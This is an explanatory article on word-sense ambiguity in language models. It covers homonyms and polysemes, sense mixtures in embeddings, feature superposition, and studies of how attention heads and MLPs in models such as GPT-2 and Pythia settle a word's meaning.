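# Word-sense ambiguity in language models: how a model settles what a word means, and whether it can hold several meanings at once

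## What is an ambiguous word, and how does a language model process one?

A written word is ambiguous when it has more than one meaning. "Bank" can mean a company that lends money or the land beside a river, and a reader usually knows which from the surrounding words without noticing that there was a choice. Linguists call each meaning a sense, and word-sense disambiguation is the task of working out which sense a word has in context.

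Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also have to work out which sense of a word is meant. A model starts with the same list of numbers for "bank" whatever the sense, yet it will continue a sentence about mortgages with interest rates and a sentence about fishing with mud and reeds. Researchers have begun to look inside models to find out how this happens, and whether a model can keep more than one sense active while it processes the text. Most of what they know comes from small or older models whose internals anyone can inspect.

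### Homographs, homonyms and polysemes

A homograph is a spelling with two or more senses. The term suits work on text models because they receive spelling but not sound. For example, "bass" the fish and "bass" the instrument are pronounced differently but spelled the same.

If a homograph's senses are unrelated, it is a homonym. The standard example is "bank". Hall Maudslay and Teufel (2022), in *Homonymy Information for English WordNet*, trace its financial sense to the Romance languages and its river sense to Old Norse, so the shared spelling is a coincidence. A word with related senses, such as "mouse", is a polyseme. The computer device took its name from the animal. Usage varies, though, and Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, apply "polysemous" to any word with several senses, including "bank".

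"Spring" is harder to classify. The linguist Peter Trudgill explains in *The season that didn't always spring to mind* that two Old English words, one for a water source and one for a leap, had merged by the end of the Middle English period. The name of the season comes from an old phrase, "the spring of the leaf". Dictionaries now normally give the word a single entry, which includes the coil. "Spring" is therefore partly a homonym by origin, but a polyseme by present-day convention. Hall Maudslay and Teufel's list of 297 English homonyms includes "bank" but neither "mouse" nor "spring". The omission is only weak evidence that "spring" isn't a homonym, because their procedure merges dictionary entries whose recorded origins coincide.

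People often disagree about whether two uses of a word are related, and Rodd, Gaskell and Marslen-Wilson (2000), in *The Advantages and Disadvantages of Semantic Ambiguity*, suggest treating homonymy and polysemy as the two ends of a continuum. The difference still affects how quickly people recognize words. They had volunteers decide as quickly as possible whether a string of letters or sounds was an English word. Volunteers responded faster to words with many related senses than to words with few, but slower to words with unrelated meanings. The slowing was clear when they heard the words but only a trend when they read them.

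Haber and Poesio (2024), in *Polysemy*, point out that the labels fit pairs of senses better than whole words. "Bank" the lender and "bank" the building are related, but neither is related to the "bank" of a river. *Semantic ambiguity effects on traditional Chinese character naming* reports that one dictionary has two entries for "bank", with six senses under each. A practical test for whether two senses are separate is to use the word once in a sentence that needs both. Jurafsky and Martin's example is "Does Air France serve breakfast and Philadelphia?", which sounds wrong because no single sense of "serve" covers both.

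Rodd (2026) writes in *Word Meaning* that "Nearly all common words are ambiguous". Ambiguous words are a minority of the English vocabulary, but they account for most of the words people use. In WordNet, a large database of English word senses, 79% of words have only one sense, according to Penn's lecture slides, *Word sense disambiguation*. But in the British National Corpus, a large sample of English, 84% of word occurrences belong to words with more than one WordNet sense.

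Homonyms are much rarer than polysemes. Haber and Poesio cite one estimate that 40% of frequent English words are polysemous and another that only about 4% of English words have unrelated meanings. Hall Maudslay and Teufel matched WordNet's definitions with those of the Oxford English Dictionary and estimated that 1.5% to 4.8% of word forms with several senses are homonyms, depending on how readily one counts entries of uncertain origin as separate words. "Bank", the usual example of ambiguity, is therefore rather untypical, and an experiment that relies on it tests an unusually clear-cut case.

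### From token to prediction

Almost all of today's large language models are transformers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call the transformer the standard architecture in an earlier draft of the same textbook.

Suppose a transformer receives the text "She sat on the bank". It first cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary; a common word such as "bank" is usually one token. It then looks up a starting vector for each token in a table. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which researchers still use a great deal, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 768 numbers and 12 layers. Its table has one row for "bank", so the starting vector is the same for lenders and for rivers, apart from some added information about the word's position. (Whether that row is itself a blend of the two senses is a separate matter, with its own evidence.)

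From there on, every token has a residual stream: a running vector that each layer adds to. A layer makes two additions. Attention brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and this is how "river" can affect "bank". The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network inside the layer, then works on one token's vector at a time. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer of GPT-2 turns a token's vector x into x″ like this:

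x′ = x + attention output

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Layers only add to the stream, so whatever was in the starting vector remains unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

After the last layer the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over all tokens j.

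Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities are always positive and add up to one, and a token with a higher score always gets a higher probability.

A language model outputs a prediction of the next token. A traditional disambiguation program picks a sense from a fixed list, but a language model has no such list and never has to name a sense. Researchers have to infer which sense it has given a word like "bank" from its internal vectors and the words it predicts afterwards.

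Most current language models are also causal, meaning that a token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it. Models are restricted this way because they learn by predicting the next word, and if that word were available to them, they could copy it instead. In "The bank was steep" and "The bank was insolvent", a causal model gives "bank" the same vector at every layer, because the text up to that point is the same. The words that settle the meaning, "steep" and "insolvent", can affect only their own vectors and those of later tokens.

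Unlike a causal model, BERT, which Google introduced in 2018, uses the text on both sides of a word. It was trained to fill in hidden words. In BERT, "steep" and "insolvent" can change the vector for "bank" itself. Many studies of word senses used BERT or its relatives, and their results may not apply to causal models.

### Three meanings of "superposition"

To say that a model holds several meanings "in superposition" can mean three different things.

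In feature superposition, a layer of a model holds more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a direction in the model's activation space that stands for some property of the input, such as French text or talk of money. A space of 768 dimensions can fit only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but it can fit many more that are nearly at right angles. The layer stores its features along these slightly overlapping directions.

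Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in networks small enough to understand completely. Each network had to squeeze a list x of invented features through a smaller number of dimensions and then rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, and errors on important features counted for more. With 20 features, 5 dimensions and every feature always active, the network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. As the researchers made the features sparser (more often zero), the network began to store extra ones, at first in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions. A version without the ReLU never stored extra features.

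A case with two features and one dimension shows why sparsity matters. One feature points in the direction +1 and the other in the direction −1. If only the first is active, at 0.8, then h is 0.8, the rebuilt values are 0.8 and −0.8, and the ReLU turns the false −0.8 into a correct zero. If both are active, at 0.8 and 0.5, then h is 0.3 and the network returns 0.3 and 0, both wrong. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. It adds little error overall as long as the two features are seldom active together. They caution that it is very unclear how far their results extend to real networks.

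Feature superposition is the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, which are single neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things. But a neuron can also be polysemantic when a layer has enough neurons for all its features. For example, if a layer has two neurons and two features that lie along its diagonals, each feature affects both neurons. Despite the similar name, polysemantic neurons have no special connection with polysemous words.

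A sense mixture is a claim about a single vector, namely that it is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors of the word's senses:

v(bank) ≈ a · v(lender) + b · v(riverside)

Parallel interpretations are two or more incompatible readings that are active in the model's state at the same time. They are most interesting when either reading can still affect the output.

The word "bank" shows that each of these can occur without the others. Suppose a model has settled entirely on the financial meaning of "bank" in "the savings bank". The direction for money may still overlap a little with the direction for French text, because the layer represents more features than it has dimensions. This overlap is feature superposition, even though "bank" has only one sense and one reading here.

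Suppose a tiny model has one dimension for money and another for rivers, and its starting vector for "bank" is (0.7, 0.3). This vector is a sense mixture, but the two features don't overlap because each has its own dimension. There are also no parallel interpretations yet. The model uses the same starting vector in "the savings bank", where the first layer might cancel the river part before anything else uses it.

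The same tiny model could also hold parallel interpretations without a sense mixture. In "They met at the bank at noon", the vector for "bank" might contain only the lender meaning, while the vector for "noon" contains only the riverside meaning of "bank". The model's state as a whole would then include both readings, even though no single vector blends them.

Some psychologists describe how people read an ambiguous word as a move from two meanings to one. In the network models that Maciejewski and Klepousniotou (2020) discuss, "bank" first produces a "blend state" in which both meanings are partly active, and the meanings then compete until only one remains. An abrupt version of this competition would be winner-take-all selection, which keeps the option with the largest activation and sets the others to zero. Softmax is gentler because it leaves every option some probability, however small.

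### How researchers measure what happens inside

Cosine distance compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It equals 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. A researcher might use it to check whether the vector for "bank" in a sentence about fishing is closer to the vector for "shore" than to the one for "lender".

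KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two probability distributions, for instance a model's predictions before and after some change:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · log(P(i) / Q(i))

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q are identical, and it grows when Q gives little probability to outcomes that are likely under P. Swapping P and Q can change the value. Using natural logarithms, it is 0.37 when P is a 90/10 split and Q is a 50/50 split, and 0.51 when they are swapped.

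A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to predict some property, such as which sense of "bank" a sentence uses. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the vectors contain that information, but the model may not use it. Minneker (2026), in *Interpretability*, therefore separates the representational evidence of probes from causal evidence.

The logit lens passes the vector from an intermediate layer through the model's output matrix, as if that layer were the last. A course page from the Bau Lab at Northeastern University illustrates it with "Miles Davis plays the", where the top prediction changes across the layers from "thing" to "jazz" to "horn" to "trumpet". The lens is less reliable at early layers. According to *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, Anthropic has argued that the vectors there are not aligned with those of the final layer,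 and has proposed a corrected lens. In that replication, the logit lens did better than the corrected lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This is evidence against the correction, at least on those two models, but it does not show that the logit lens is reliable at early layers.

Activation patching provides causal evidence of where a model represents a word's sense. A researcher runs a model on "She fished from the bank" and on "She borrowed from the bank", then copies the vector for "bank" at one layer from the fishing run into the borrowing run. If the model's predictions shift from loans toward water, the vector at that layer carried the word's sense.

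Ablation removes a component, or replaces its activation with zero or an average, to see what depended on it. A large effect shows that the component mattered, but a small effect is harder to interpret because other components may perform the same function.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. It is trained to reconstruct the activations accurately, with a penalty for using many features at once. If a layer holds its features in superposition, an SAE is meant to separate them, and the lender and riverside meanings of "bank" might appear as separate entries. Which features the list includes depends on its length and the training data, so a feature missing from the list may still be in the model.

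## Does a word start out as a mixture of its senses?

A transformer's embedding table has only one row for "bank", so that row has to represent both the lender and the riverside. During training, every occurrence of "bank" adjusts the row, whichever sense the writer meant.

One would expect a word's vector to be a compromise between its senses. There is good evidence that the word vectors used before transformers are mixtures of a word's senses, weighted by how common each sense is. The evidence is less direct for the starting vectors of transformers.

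### One vector for every use of a word

Word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) learn a single vector for each word from the words that occur near it in a large collection of text. Words that appear in similar surroundings get similar vectors. These vectors are called static because they stay the same in every sentence, with no later layers to adapt them.

*SENSE2VEC* (Trask, Michalak and Liu, 2015) lists the nearest neighbours of some ambiguous words in word2vec. The six words closest to "bank" were "banks", "banking", "hsbc", "citibank", "lender" and "lending", none of which relates to rivers. Those closest to "apple" were all about technology rather than fruit, starting with "iphone" and "ipad". If a word's vector is a mixture of its senses, a rare sense can contribute too little to show up in a list of neighbours.

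### The weighted sum

Arora, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, worked out what form the mixture should take. They imagined going through a corpus by hand and relabelling each "bank" as either "bank-lender" or "bank-riverside". One could then train a separate vector for each label while keeping all other words' vectors fixed. Under their assumptions, the ordinary vector for "bank" is approximately a weighted sum of these two:

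v(bank) ≈ f₁/(f₁ + f₂) · v(lender) + f₂/(f₁ + f₂) · v(riverside)

Here f₁ and f₂ are the number of times each sense occurs in the corpus, so each weight is that sense's share of the word's uses.

Take a toy model whose vectors have three axes: word form, finance and river. The word-form axis stands for whatever belongs to the word "bank" in either sense, such as its spelling. Let the lender sense be (1, 1.2, 0) and the riverside sense (1, 0, 1.2), and suppose that people use the lender sense twice as often. Then

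v(bank) = 2/3 · (1, 1.2, 0) + 1/3 · (1, 0, 1.2) = (1.0, 0.8, 0.4)

In this toy model, "bank" starts from the vector (1.0, 0.8, 0.4) in every sentence. This vector is closer to the more common lender sense (cosine distance 0.06) than to the riverside sense (0.29), but it is identical to neither. If the lender sense were nine times as common as the riverside sense, the starting vector would be (1.0, 1.08, 0.12), and the riverside sense would be almost absent from it, much as the fruit sense was for "apple".

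The proof relies on a simplified account of how text comes about. Each short stretch of text has a topic, represented by a vector c, which is drawn at random from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The words in the stretch are then drawn independently of one another, with probabilities

p(w | c) = exp(c · v(w)) / Z(c)

where Z(c) makes the probabilities add up to one. If c points toward finance, words such as "loan" become likely. Arora and colleagues also assume that Z(c) depends almost entirely on the length of c and hardly on its direction.

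From this they derive that a word's vector is approximately a linear transformation of the average of the vectors around it, and that the transformation is the same for every word. If two-thirds of the passages containing "bank" are about lending and the rest are about rivers, the overall average is two-thirds of the lending average plus one-third of the river average, and a linear transformation preserves those proportions. The result becomes exact for this average only as the corpus grows without limit.

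Real text is not written this way. Word order makes no difference in the model, so the formula needed testing on vectors from real text. To create ambiguous words, Arora and colleagues picked pairs of unrelated words at random, replaced both words of each pair with one invented word throughout Wikipedia, and trained a vector for the invented word. They already had vectors for the two original words, so they could compare the trained vector with the sum the formula predicted.

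With 10 such pairs, the cosine between the trained and predicted GloVe vectors averaged 0.91, an angle of about 24 degrees. With 30,000 pairs, enough to replace about 90% of the vocabulary, the average was still 0.77. Two random vectors in 300 dimensions would be nearly at right angles, so this is strong agreement, but the formula is clearly an approximation.

They also tested natural ambiguous words, using WordNet's definitions and example sentences to build a vector for each sense. If the formula holds, a word's vector should lie close to the space of all weighted sums of its sense vectors. The average cosine between the word's vector and that space was 0.72 to 0.76, depending on the type of word vector. For a random vector and three random sense vectors, it would be about 0.1. This supports the idea that a word's vector is a weighted sum of its sense vectors, but it doesn't test whether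 the weights match the senses' frequencies, because the space includes sums with any weights.

### Getting the senses back out

The formula alone does not identify the senses. The vector (1.0, 0.8, 0.4) is also an equal mixture of (1, 1.6, 0) and (1, 0, 0.8), and it can be split in infinitely many other ways.

Arora and colleagues narrowed the choice by splitting up all the words at once. The clothing sense of "tie" occurs in the same kind of text as "shoe" and "jacket", so a single clothing direction could help to account for all three. They used a method called sparse coding to find a set of shared directions A₁, A₂ and so on, such that each word's vector is close to a weighted sum of a few of them:

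v(w) = α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + error, with at most five of the weights α different from zero

The method adjusts both the directions and the weights to make the errors small. On 300-dimensional vectors trained on 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, about 2,000 directions worked best. Allowing more than five directions per word mostly added noise. The method didn't require the weights to be positive, but most were, as one would expect if they reflect how often a sense occurs.

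"Spring" came out as follows:

| Words nearest to the direction | Apparent sense of "spring" |
|---|---|
| beginning, until, months | season |
| dampers, brakes, suspension | coil |
| flower, flowers, flowering | season |
| creek, brook, river | water |
| humid, winters, warm | season |

All three senses appear, but three of the five directions are for the season. The directions are closer to topics than to dictionary senses, and Arora and colleagues call them "atoms of discourse". For "tie", the method found directions for clothing, sports leagues, drawn matches, electrical wiring and, last, opera singers. The opera singers were a mistake, and Arora and colleagues report that the last one or two directions for a word are often wrong.

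A test of how well the method recovers senses used 200 ambiguous words. For each word, the method chose from 20 candidate senses, some real and some taken from other words, each given as a list of eight related words. When it picked four candidates per word, 65% of its picks were right and it found 75% of the real senses. Graduate students who were not native English speakers did about equally well. However, the scoring used the word's whole vector as well as the recovered directions, because 2,000 directions are too few to represent all the senses in WordNet.

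Sparse autoencoders later applied much the same idea to the activations inside transformers.

### A separate vector for each sense

One can also avoid the mixture by giving each sense of a word its own vector. Trask and colleagues describe how Reisinger and Mooney did this in 2010 by sorting a word's contexts into clusters and building one vector per cluster. In 2012 Huang and colleagues labelled every occurrence of a word with its cluster and trained new vectors on the labelled text.

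Trask and colleagues' sense2vec method replaced the clusters with labels, such as parts of speech, assigned by existing software. The noun "apple" had "pear" and "peach" among its neighbours, while the proper noun had "microsoft". Using these vectors reduced the errors made by a program that analyses sentence structure by over 8% on average across six languages.

Part-of-speech labels can't separate the lender and riverside senses of "bank", though, because both are nouns. The nearest neighbours of the noun "bank" were still "banks", "banking" and "lender". All these methods also require a person or program to choose the sense before looking up the vector. A transformer instead looks up one vector, and its layers then adapt it to the context.

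### What carries over to transformers

A transformer's embedding table also has no separate rows for a word's different senses. It may have several rows for one word, because many vocabularies treat "Bank" and "bank" as different tokens, but these differ in spelling, not meaning.

The proof does not carry over to transformers. It concerns vectors that reflect which words occur near one another, but a transformer learns its embedding table together with its layers, which can compensate for whatever the table lacks. In principle, the row for "bank" could simply identify the word, without encoding anything about money or rivers, and the layers could supply all the meaning.

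In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) tested this possibility on RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT. They sorted its 50,265 starting vectors into 200 clusters and inspected them. Many clusters contained only word fragments or symbols, but 67 clearly grouped words by meaning. One held financial terms such as "funding" and "money", and another held geographic terms such as "river" and "beach".

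They also compared the clusters with people's ratings of thousands of words. In 60 clusters, the ratings for concreteness (how far a word refers to something one can perceive) were distributed in a way that would almost never occur in a random set of words. The same was true of pleasantness in 27 clusters. The starting vectors in this model therefore contain some information about meaning. But the clustering method puts each token into exactly one cluster, so it could not have shown that "bank" belongs partly with money and partly with rivers.

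Other research looks for ambiguity in the shape of the embedding space. If "bank" belongs among both the finance words and the river words, the two regions might meet at that word, like two sheets pinched together at a point. *Topology of Word Embeddings* (2020) linked such irregular points to words with several meanings.

In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) searched for irregular points in the starting vectors of GPT-2, Llemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. For each token, they measured how quickly the number of other tokens within a given distance grows as that distance increases. In a smooth space this growth follows a regular pattern, so an abrupt departure indicates an irregularity. They found irregular tokens in all four models and suggested that ambiguity might be a cause. However, nearly all of the irregular tokens in Pythia were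 word fragments or meaningless bits of text, and fragments were also common among the irregular tokens in Llemma and Mistral, so the result is weak evidence about words like "bank".

A sense mixture is therefore a reasonable guess about a transformer's starting vectors. The older word vectors have passed a much more direct test.

### Training models on artificial homonyms

Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, brought the invented-word method to transformers. They combined pairs of very dissimilar words into artificial homonyms. For example, "structalade" replaced both "structure" and "marmalade". For comparison, they combined similar words into artificial general terms, such as "papango" for "mango" and "papaya".

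They started from two collections of simple text, one of cooking recipes and one of children's stories, and made 48 altered versions with between 1 and 50 invented words, each standing in for two real words. In half of the versions, the invented word replaced every occurrence of both real words. In the others, it replaced only half of the occurrences, so "structalade" appeared alongside "structure" and "marmalade", much as "bank" exists alongside "lender". They then trained small GPT-2-type models from scratch, with 6 layers and vectors of 384 numbers, three times on each altered version and on each original collection.

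The models trained on fully replaced text became better at predicting the next token overall. The gain closely followed the fall in the ratio of distinct tokens to total tokens, and prediction is easier when there are fewer different tokens to choose from. Part of the gain may also come from the tokenizer splitting the invented words into several pieces, since the rest of "structalade" is easy to guess once its first pieces have appeared. With half replacement, overall accuracy did not change significantly.

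The models predicted passages containing the artificial homonyms less accurately than passages without them, even after full replacement. When the original words remained in use, the drop in accuracy was even larger for passages containing those words. By contrast, after full replacement, passages containing the artificial general terms were easier to predict than passages without them. This suggests that the difficulty comes from combining unrelated meanings and not just from using an unfamiliar word. But this compares different passages, so some of the gap may reflect their subject matter.

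Regneri and colleagues first examined the weights to find where in the model ambiguity has an effect. As the number of invented words rose, the MLP weights became more evenly spread over their possible directions, mostly in the middle layers. But this happened only with the recipes, and the artificial general terms had the same effect, so the change is not specific to ambiguity.

They then examined activations, using sentences such as "This is another structalade, like the other one", and added a clue by replacing "one" with "marmalade". In the middle layers, the clue moved the vector at the end of the sentence toward the vector for a similar sentence about marmalade. Sentences with the artificial general terms showed no such movement. This is consistent with disambiguation in the middle layers, but the clue is itself the word "marmalade", and sentences may have similar vectors simply because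 they share a word. The general terms are also an imperfect control because "mango" and "papaya" are so alike that there is little room for movement between them.

In sentences without a clue to the meaning, the artificial homonyms tended to be closer to whichever original word was more frequent. This is as expected from the weights in Arora and colleagues' formula, although the measurement was taken from later layers and not from the starting vectors.

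Regneri and colleagues found no change in the table of starting vectors. They suggest that a model's parameters change only where the model disambiguates. A simpler explanation is that "structalade" had no row of its own in which its two senses could have mixed, because the tokenizer cut the word into pieces. "Bank" does have its own row, but the experiment doesn't show what that row contains. Invented words that were single tokens would give a better test.

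### Is it a quantum superposition?

Arora and colleagues write that a word's senses lie in "linear superposition", and Trask and colleagues also use the term "superposition". In quantum physics, a particle can be in a superposition of two states until a measurement gives one of them. By analogy, "bank" would mean both lender and riverside until the context "collapses" it into one.

In *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, the physicist Svozil (2026) argues that the comparison with quantum physics is mostly superficial, though the two fields share some mathematics. Both represent states as vectors, and both make use of the fact that vectors in a space with many dimensions can easily be almost at right angles. Two random directions in 768 dimensions, for example, typically have a cosine of only about 0.04. Such small overlaps make feature superposition possible in a language model. In physics,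 small overlaps between states of the environment help to explain why large objects don't show quantum effects. But that explanation requires a system that interacts with its surroundings according to quantum laws, which a transformer doesn't have.

The comparison fails more clearly for ambiguous words. An equal quantum superposition of two states can be written as

(|lender⟩ + e^(iφ) |riverside⟩) / √2

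The angle φ is called the relative phase. Measuring whether the state is lender or riverside gives each answer with probability 1/2, whatever φ is. But the phase does affect another measurement that quantum theory allows on the same state, with outcomes "plus" and "minus". The probability of "plus" is cos²(φ/2), so "plus" is certain when φ is 0 and impossible when φ is 180 degrees.

The weights 2/3 and 1/3 in the toy example are ordinary proportions that describe how often people use each sense, and they have no phase. Nothing in the example corresponds to the Born rule, which quantum theory uses to turn a state into probabilities of measurement outcomes. A sense mixture is an average over a whole corpus and contains no information about which sense a particular "bank" has.

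"Collapse" is only a figure of speech for how a model settles on a word's sense. A quantum measurement has a random outcome, but a transformer that receives "river bank" computes its vector for "bank" by a fixed series of additions and multiplications, so the same text leads to the same result. Chance usually comes in only when a program draws the next token from the softmax probabilities, and that draw doesn't choose a sense for "bank".

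One can still borrow the mathematics of quantum theory without claiming that language is quantum. Meyer and Lewis (2020), in *Modelling Lexical Ambiguity with Density Matrices*, represent a word by a matrix of the kind that physicists use when they are uncertain which state a system is in. If "bright" means "shiny" two-thirds of the time and "clever" one-third of the time, its matrix is

2/3 · v(shiny) v(shiny)ᵀ + 1/3 · v(clever) v(clever)ᵀ

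Such a matrix records which properties occur together, and a sum of vectors loses this information. In the toy example, leaving out a rescaling step, the entry that pairs finance with river is 0 for "bank", because neither sense involves both. An unambiguous word that always involved both finance and rivers could have the same vector, (1.0, 0.8, 0.4), but its entry would be 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The vector alone therefore doesn't show whether a word has two separate senses or one blended sense. Meyer and Lewis's best model did better on most of their disambiguation tests than the vector-based methods they compared it with, including BERT used as a sentence encoder.

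Svozil also proposes an experiment that needs no quantum theory. In the toy example, both senses of "bank" have the value 1 on the word-form axis. A real model might likewise have a component that all senses of a word share. To test this, a researcher would estimate the component from labelled examples at one layer, then check on new examples whether a single value fits all the senses about as well as a separate value for each.

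## How does the surrounding text change the word's vector?

In the toy example, "bank" starts as (1.0, 0.8, 0.4) whether the text is about loans or rivers. Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, so any later difference between the two uses must come from it. This calculation can be done by hand, but finding the parts of a trained model that carry it out for ambiguous words is much harder, and the most detailed study covers two small models.

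### One attention head, step by step

Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and add their separate results to the residual stream. A head uses three matrices of learned weights, Q, K and V, to turn every token's vector x into a query, a key and a value:

q = Qx, k = Kx, v = Vx

The head compares the query of the token it is updating with the key of each token it can attend to, including that token itself. The score between token i and token j is

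s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

where d is the number of entries in a query or key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing just because the vectors are long. Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights a(i, j). The head adds up the values in proportion to these weights, and a fourth matrix, O, converts the sum back to the size of the residual stream:

output(i) = O · Σ a(i, j) v(j)

Suppose the toy model receives "the muddy bank". To keep the arithmetic short, let queries and keys be single numbers, so that d = 1, and let O leave the values unchanged. If the query for "bank" is 1.1, the head might do the following:

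| Token | Key | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| muddy | 1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | (0, 0, 1.5) | (0, 0, 0.9) |
| bank | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The weights follow from exp(1.1) ≈ 3 and exp(0) = 1, which give "muddy" a share of 3/5. The head then adds its output to the vector for "bank":

(1.0, 0.8, 0.4) + (0, 0, 0.9) = (1.0, 0.8, 1.3)

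The river value is now larger than the finance value. The vector's cosine distance to the riverside sense has fallen from 0.29 to 0.10, and its distance to the lender sense has risen from 0.06 to 0.31. But the finance value is still 0.8, because the head added a river meaning without erasing the financial one. A later component could still use either meaning.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same process for "We were sitting on the river bank", where a high attention score makes the value of "river" a large part of the output for "bank". The value matters as much as the weight, because a weight of 0.6 would change nothing if the value for "muddy" were (0, 0, 0). Many studies report only attention weights, which show where a head takes information from but not what that information is.

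### What the MLP layers can add

The MLP works on "bank" alone, after attention has added its output. Because it isn't linear, it can respond to a combination of properties. Imagine a neuron in the toy model whose activation is

ReLU(river − finance)

and which adds (0, −1.6, 0) to the stream, multiplied by that activation. After "muddy", river minus finance is 1.3 − 0.8 = 0.5, so the neuron adds (0, −0.8, 0) and "bank" becomes (1.0, 0, 1.3). The financial meaning is gone. Without a clue, river minus finance is −0.4, so the neuron stays at zero and both meanings remain. An MLP could therefore finish what attention began, though nothing in the architecture requires a neuron like this one.

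The clearest evidence of components working together in this way comes from a study of word pieces rather than word senses. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split ordinary words into two tokens, such as "po" and "or" for "poor", and examined how Llama-2-7B recombines them. They measured success by comparing the vector at the last token with the vector for the unsplit word, both taken near the end of the model. They then paired a split that worked with one that failed and copied activations from the successful run into the failed one.

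When the two words shared their last piece, as "poor" and "error" do, copying the attention output at one early layer closed 53% of the gap between failure and success. Three heads together accounted for 39%. When the words shared their first piece instead, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP output closed 53%. So attention brought a small signal from the earlier piece, and the MLP combined it with what was already there. Busigin and Pinter found the same split between attention and the MLP in twelve models.

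A phrase like "muddy bank" may work differently from a split word. Copying the attention output closed 51% of the gap for split words, but about 6% for ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". But "the" and "a" hardly change what "cat" means, so pairs like "muddy bank" and "savings bank" would make a fairer comparison.

*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) found that in a small artificial task, MLPs tend to learn simple associations, such as which word often follows another, while attention uses the particular context. It found a similar difference in Pythia models. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) reports that MLPs in BERT and GPT-2 strengthen certain word combinations, but that neighbouring components partly cancel this effect, so we can't judge what an MLP contributes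 to the vector for "bank" from its output alone.

Few individual neurons seem to specialise in one sense of a word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, found that fewer than 1% of MLP neurons respond much more strongly to one sense than to another. In models with up to 345 million parameters, ablating these neurons changed predictions three to five times as much as ablating the same number of other neurons, but both changes were tiny.

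### "Marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb"

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) searched for the attention heads that move information from a clue in the context to an ambiguous word. They used Pythia, a family of causal models ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Its developers trained every model on the same data and released copies saved at many points during training, so researchers can follow how an ability develops.

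The test sentences came from *RAW-C* (Trott and Bergen, 2021), which covers 112 ambiguous English words. Each word appears in four sentences, two for each sense. For example, "She liked the marinated lamb" refers to meat, and "She liked the friendly lamb" refers to an animal. The four sentences for each word form six pairs, two with the same sense and four with different senses, which gives 672 pairs across all the words. People rated each pair from 1 (unrelated meanings) to 5 (same meaning).

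In the collection, the words that clarify a verb's meaning come after it, as in "broke the promise". A causal model can't use later words when it computes the verb's vector, so Rivière and Trott kept only the nouns, where the clarifying word comes just before. This left 504 pairs, 318 with polysemes and 186 with homonyms.

For each pair, they measured the cosine distance between the two vectors for the ambiguous word and checked how well the distances predicted people's ratings. They report R², the share of the variation in the ratings that the distances account for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The figures below are for each model's best layer, and the figure for people reflects how well the raters agreed with one another.

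| | R² |
|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 0.15 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.524 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.598 |
| People | 0.64 |

On average, a model with ten times as many parameters scored about 0.16 higher, but the gains shrank at larger sizes. Pythia-410M reached 92% of Pythia-12B's score with about 3% of its parameters, and Pythia-6.9B scored highest.

Cosine distance is an imperfect measure of sense. Trott and Bergen compared cosine distances from BERT and an older model, ELMo, with people's judgments of similarity. The distances underestimated the difference people saw between separate senses of a homonym and overestimated the difference they saw between uses of the same sense.

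A high R² also doesn't prove that a model has settled on a sense. The two vectors for "lamb" could differ because one contains some information about "marinated" and the other about "friendly". Adjectives that point to the same sense often have related meanings, so a model that just copied information from each adjective into the next noun's vector would probably get a fairly high R².

The models learned to separate the senses suddenly. R² jumped at training steps 1,000 and 2,000, after about 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. By step 2,000, 1.4% of the way through training, Pythia-14M was close to its final score. The larger models kept improving well after that.

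### Heads that attend to the clue

To find candidate heads, Rivière and Trott measured each head's attention from the ambiguous word to its clue, for example from "lamb" to "marinated". They then looked for heads whose attention to the clue rose during training at the same time as R².

Two heads stood out in layer 3 of Pythia-14M, which Rivière and Trott label (3,1) and (3,2). By the end of training, (3,2) gave the clue an average weight of 0.76, far more than a typical head in that model. Changes in certain heads accounted for up to 77% of the variation in R² over training. Pythia-410M had many more candidates, most of them in layers 1 to 4 and some in the last three layers.

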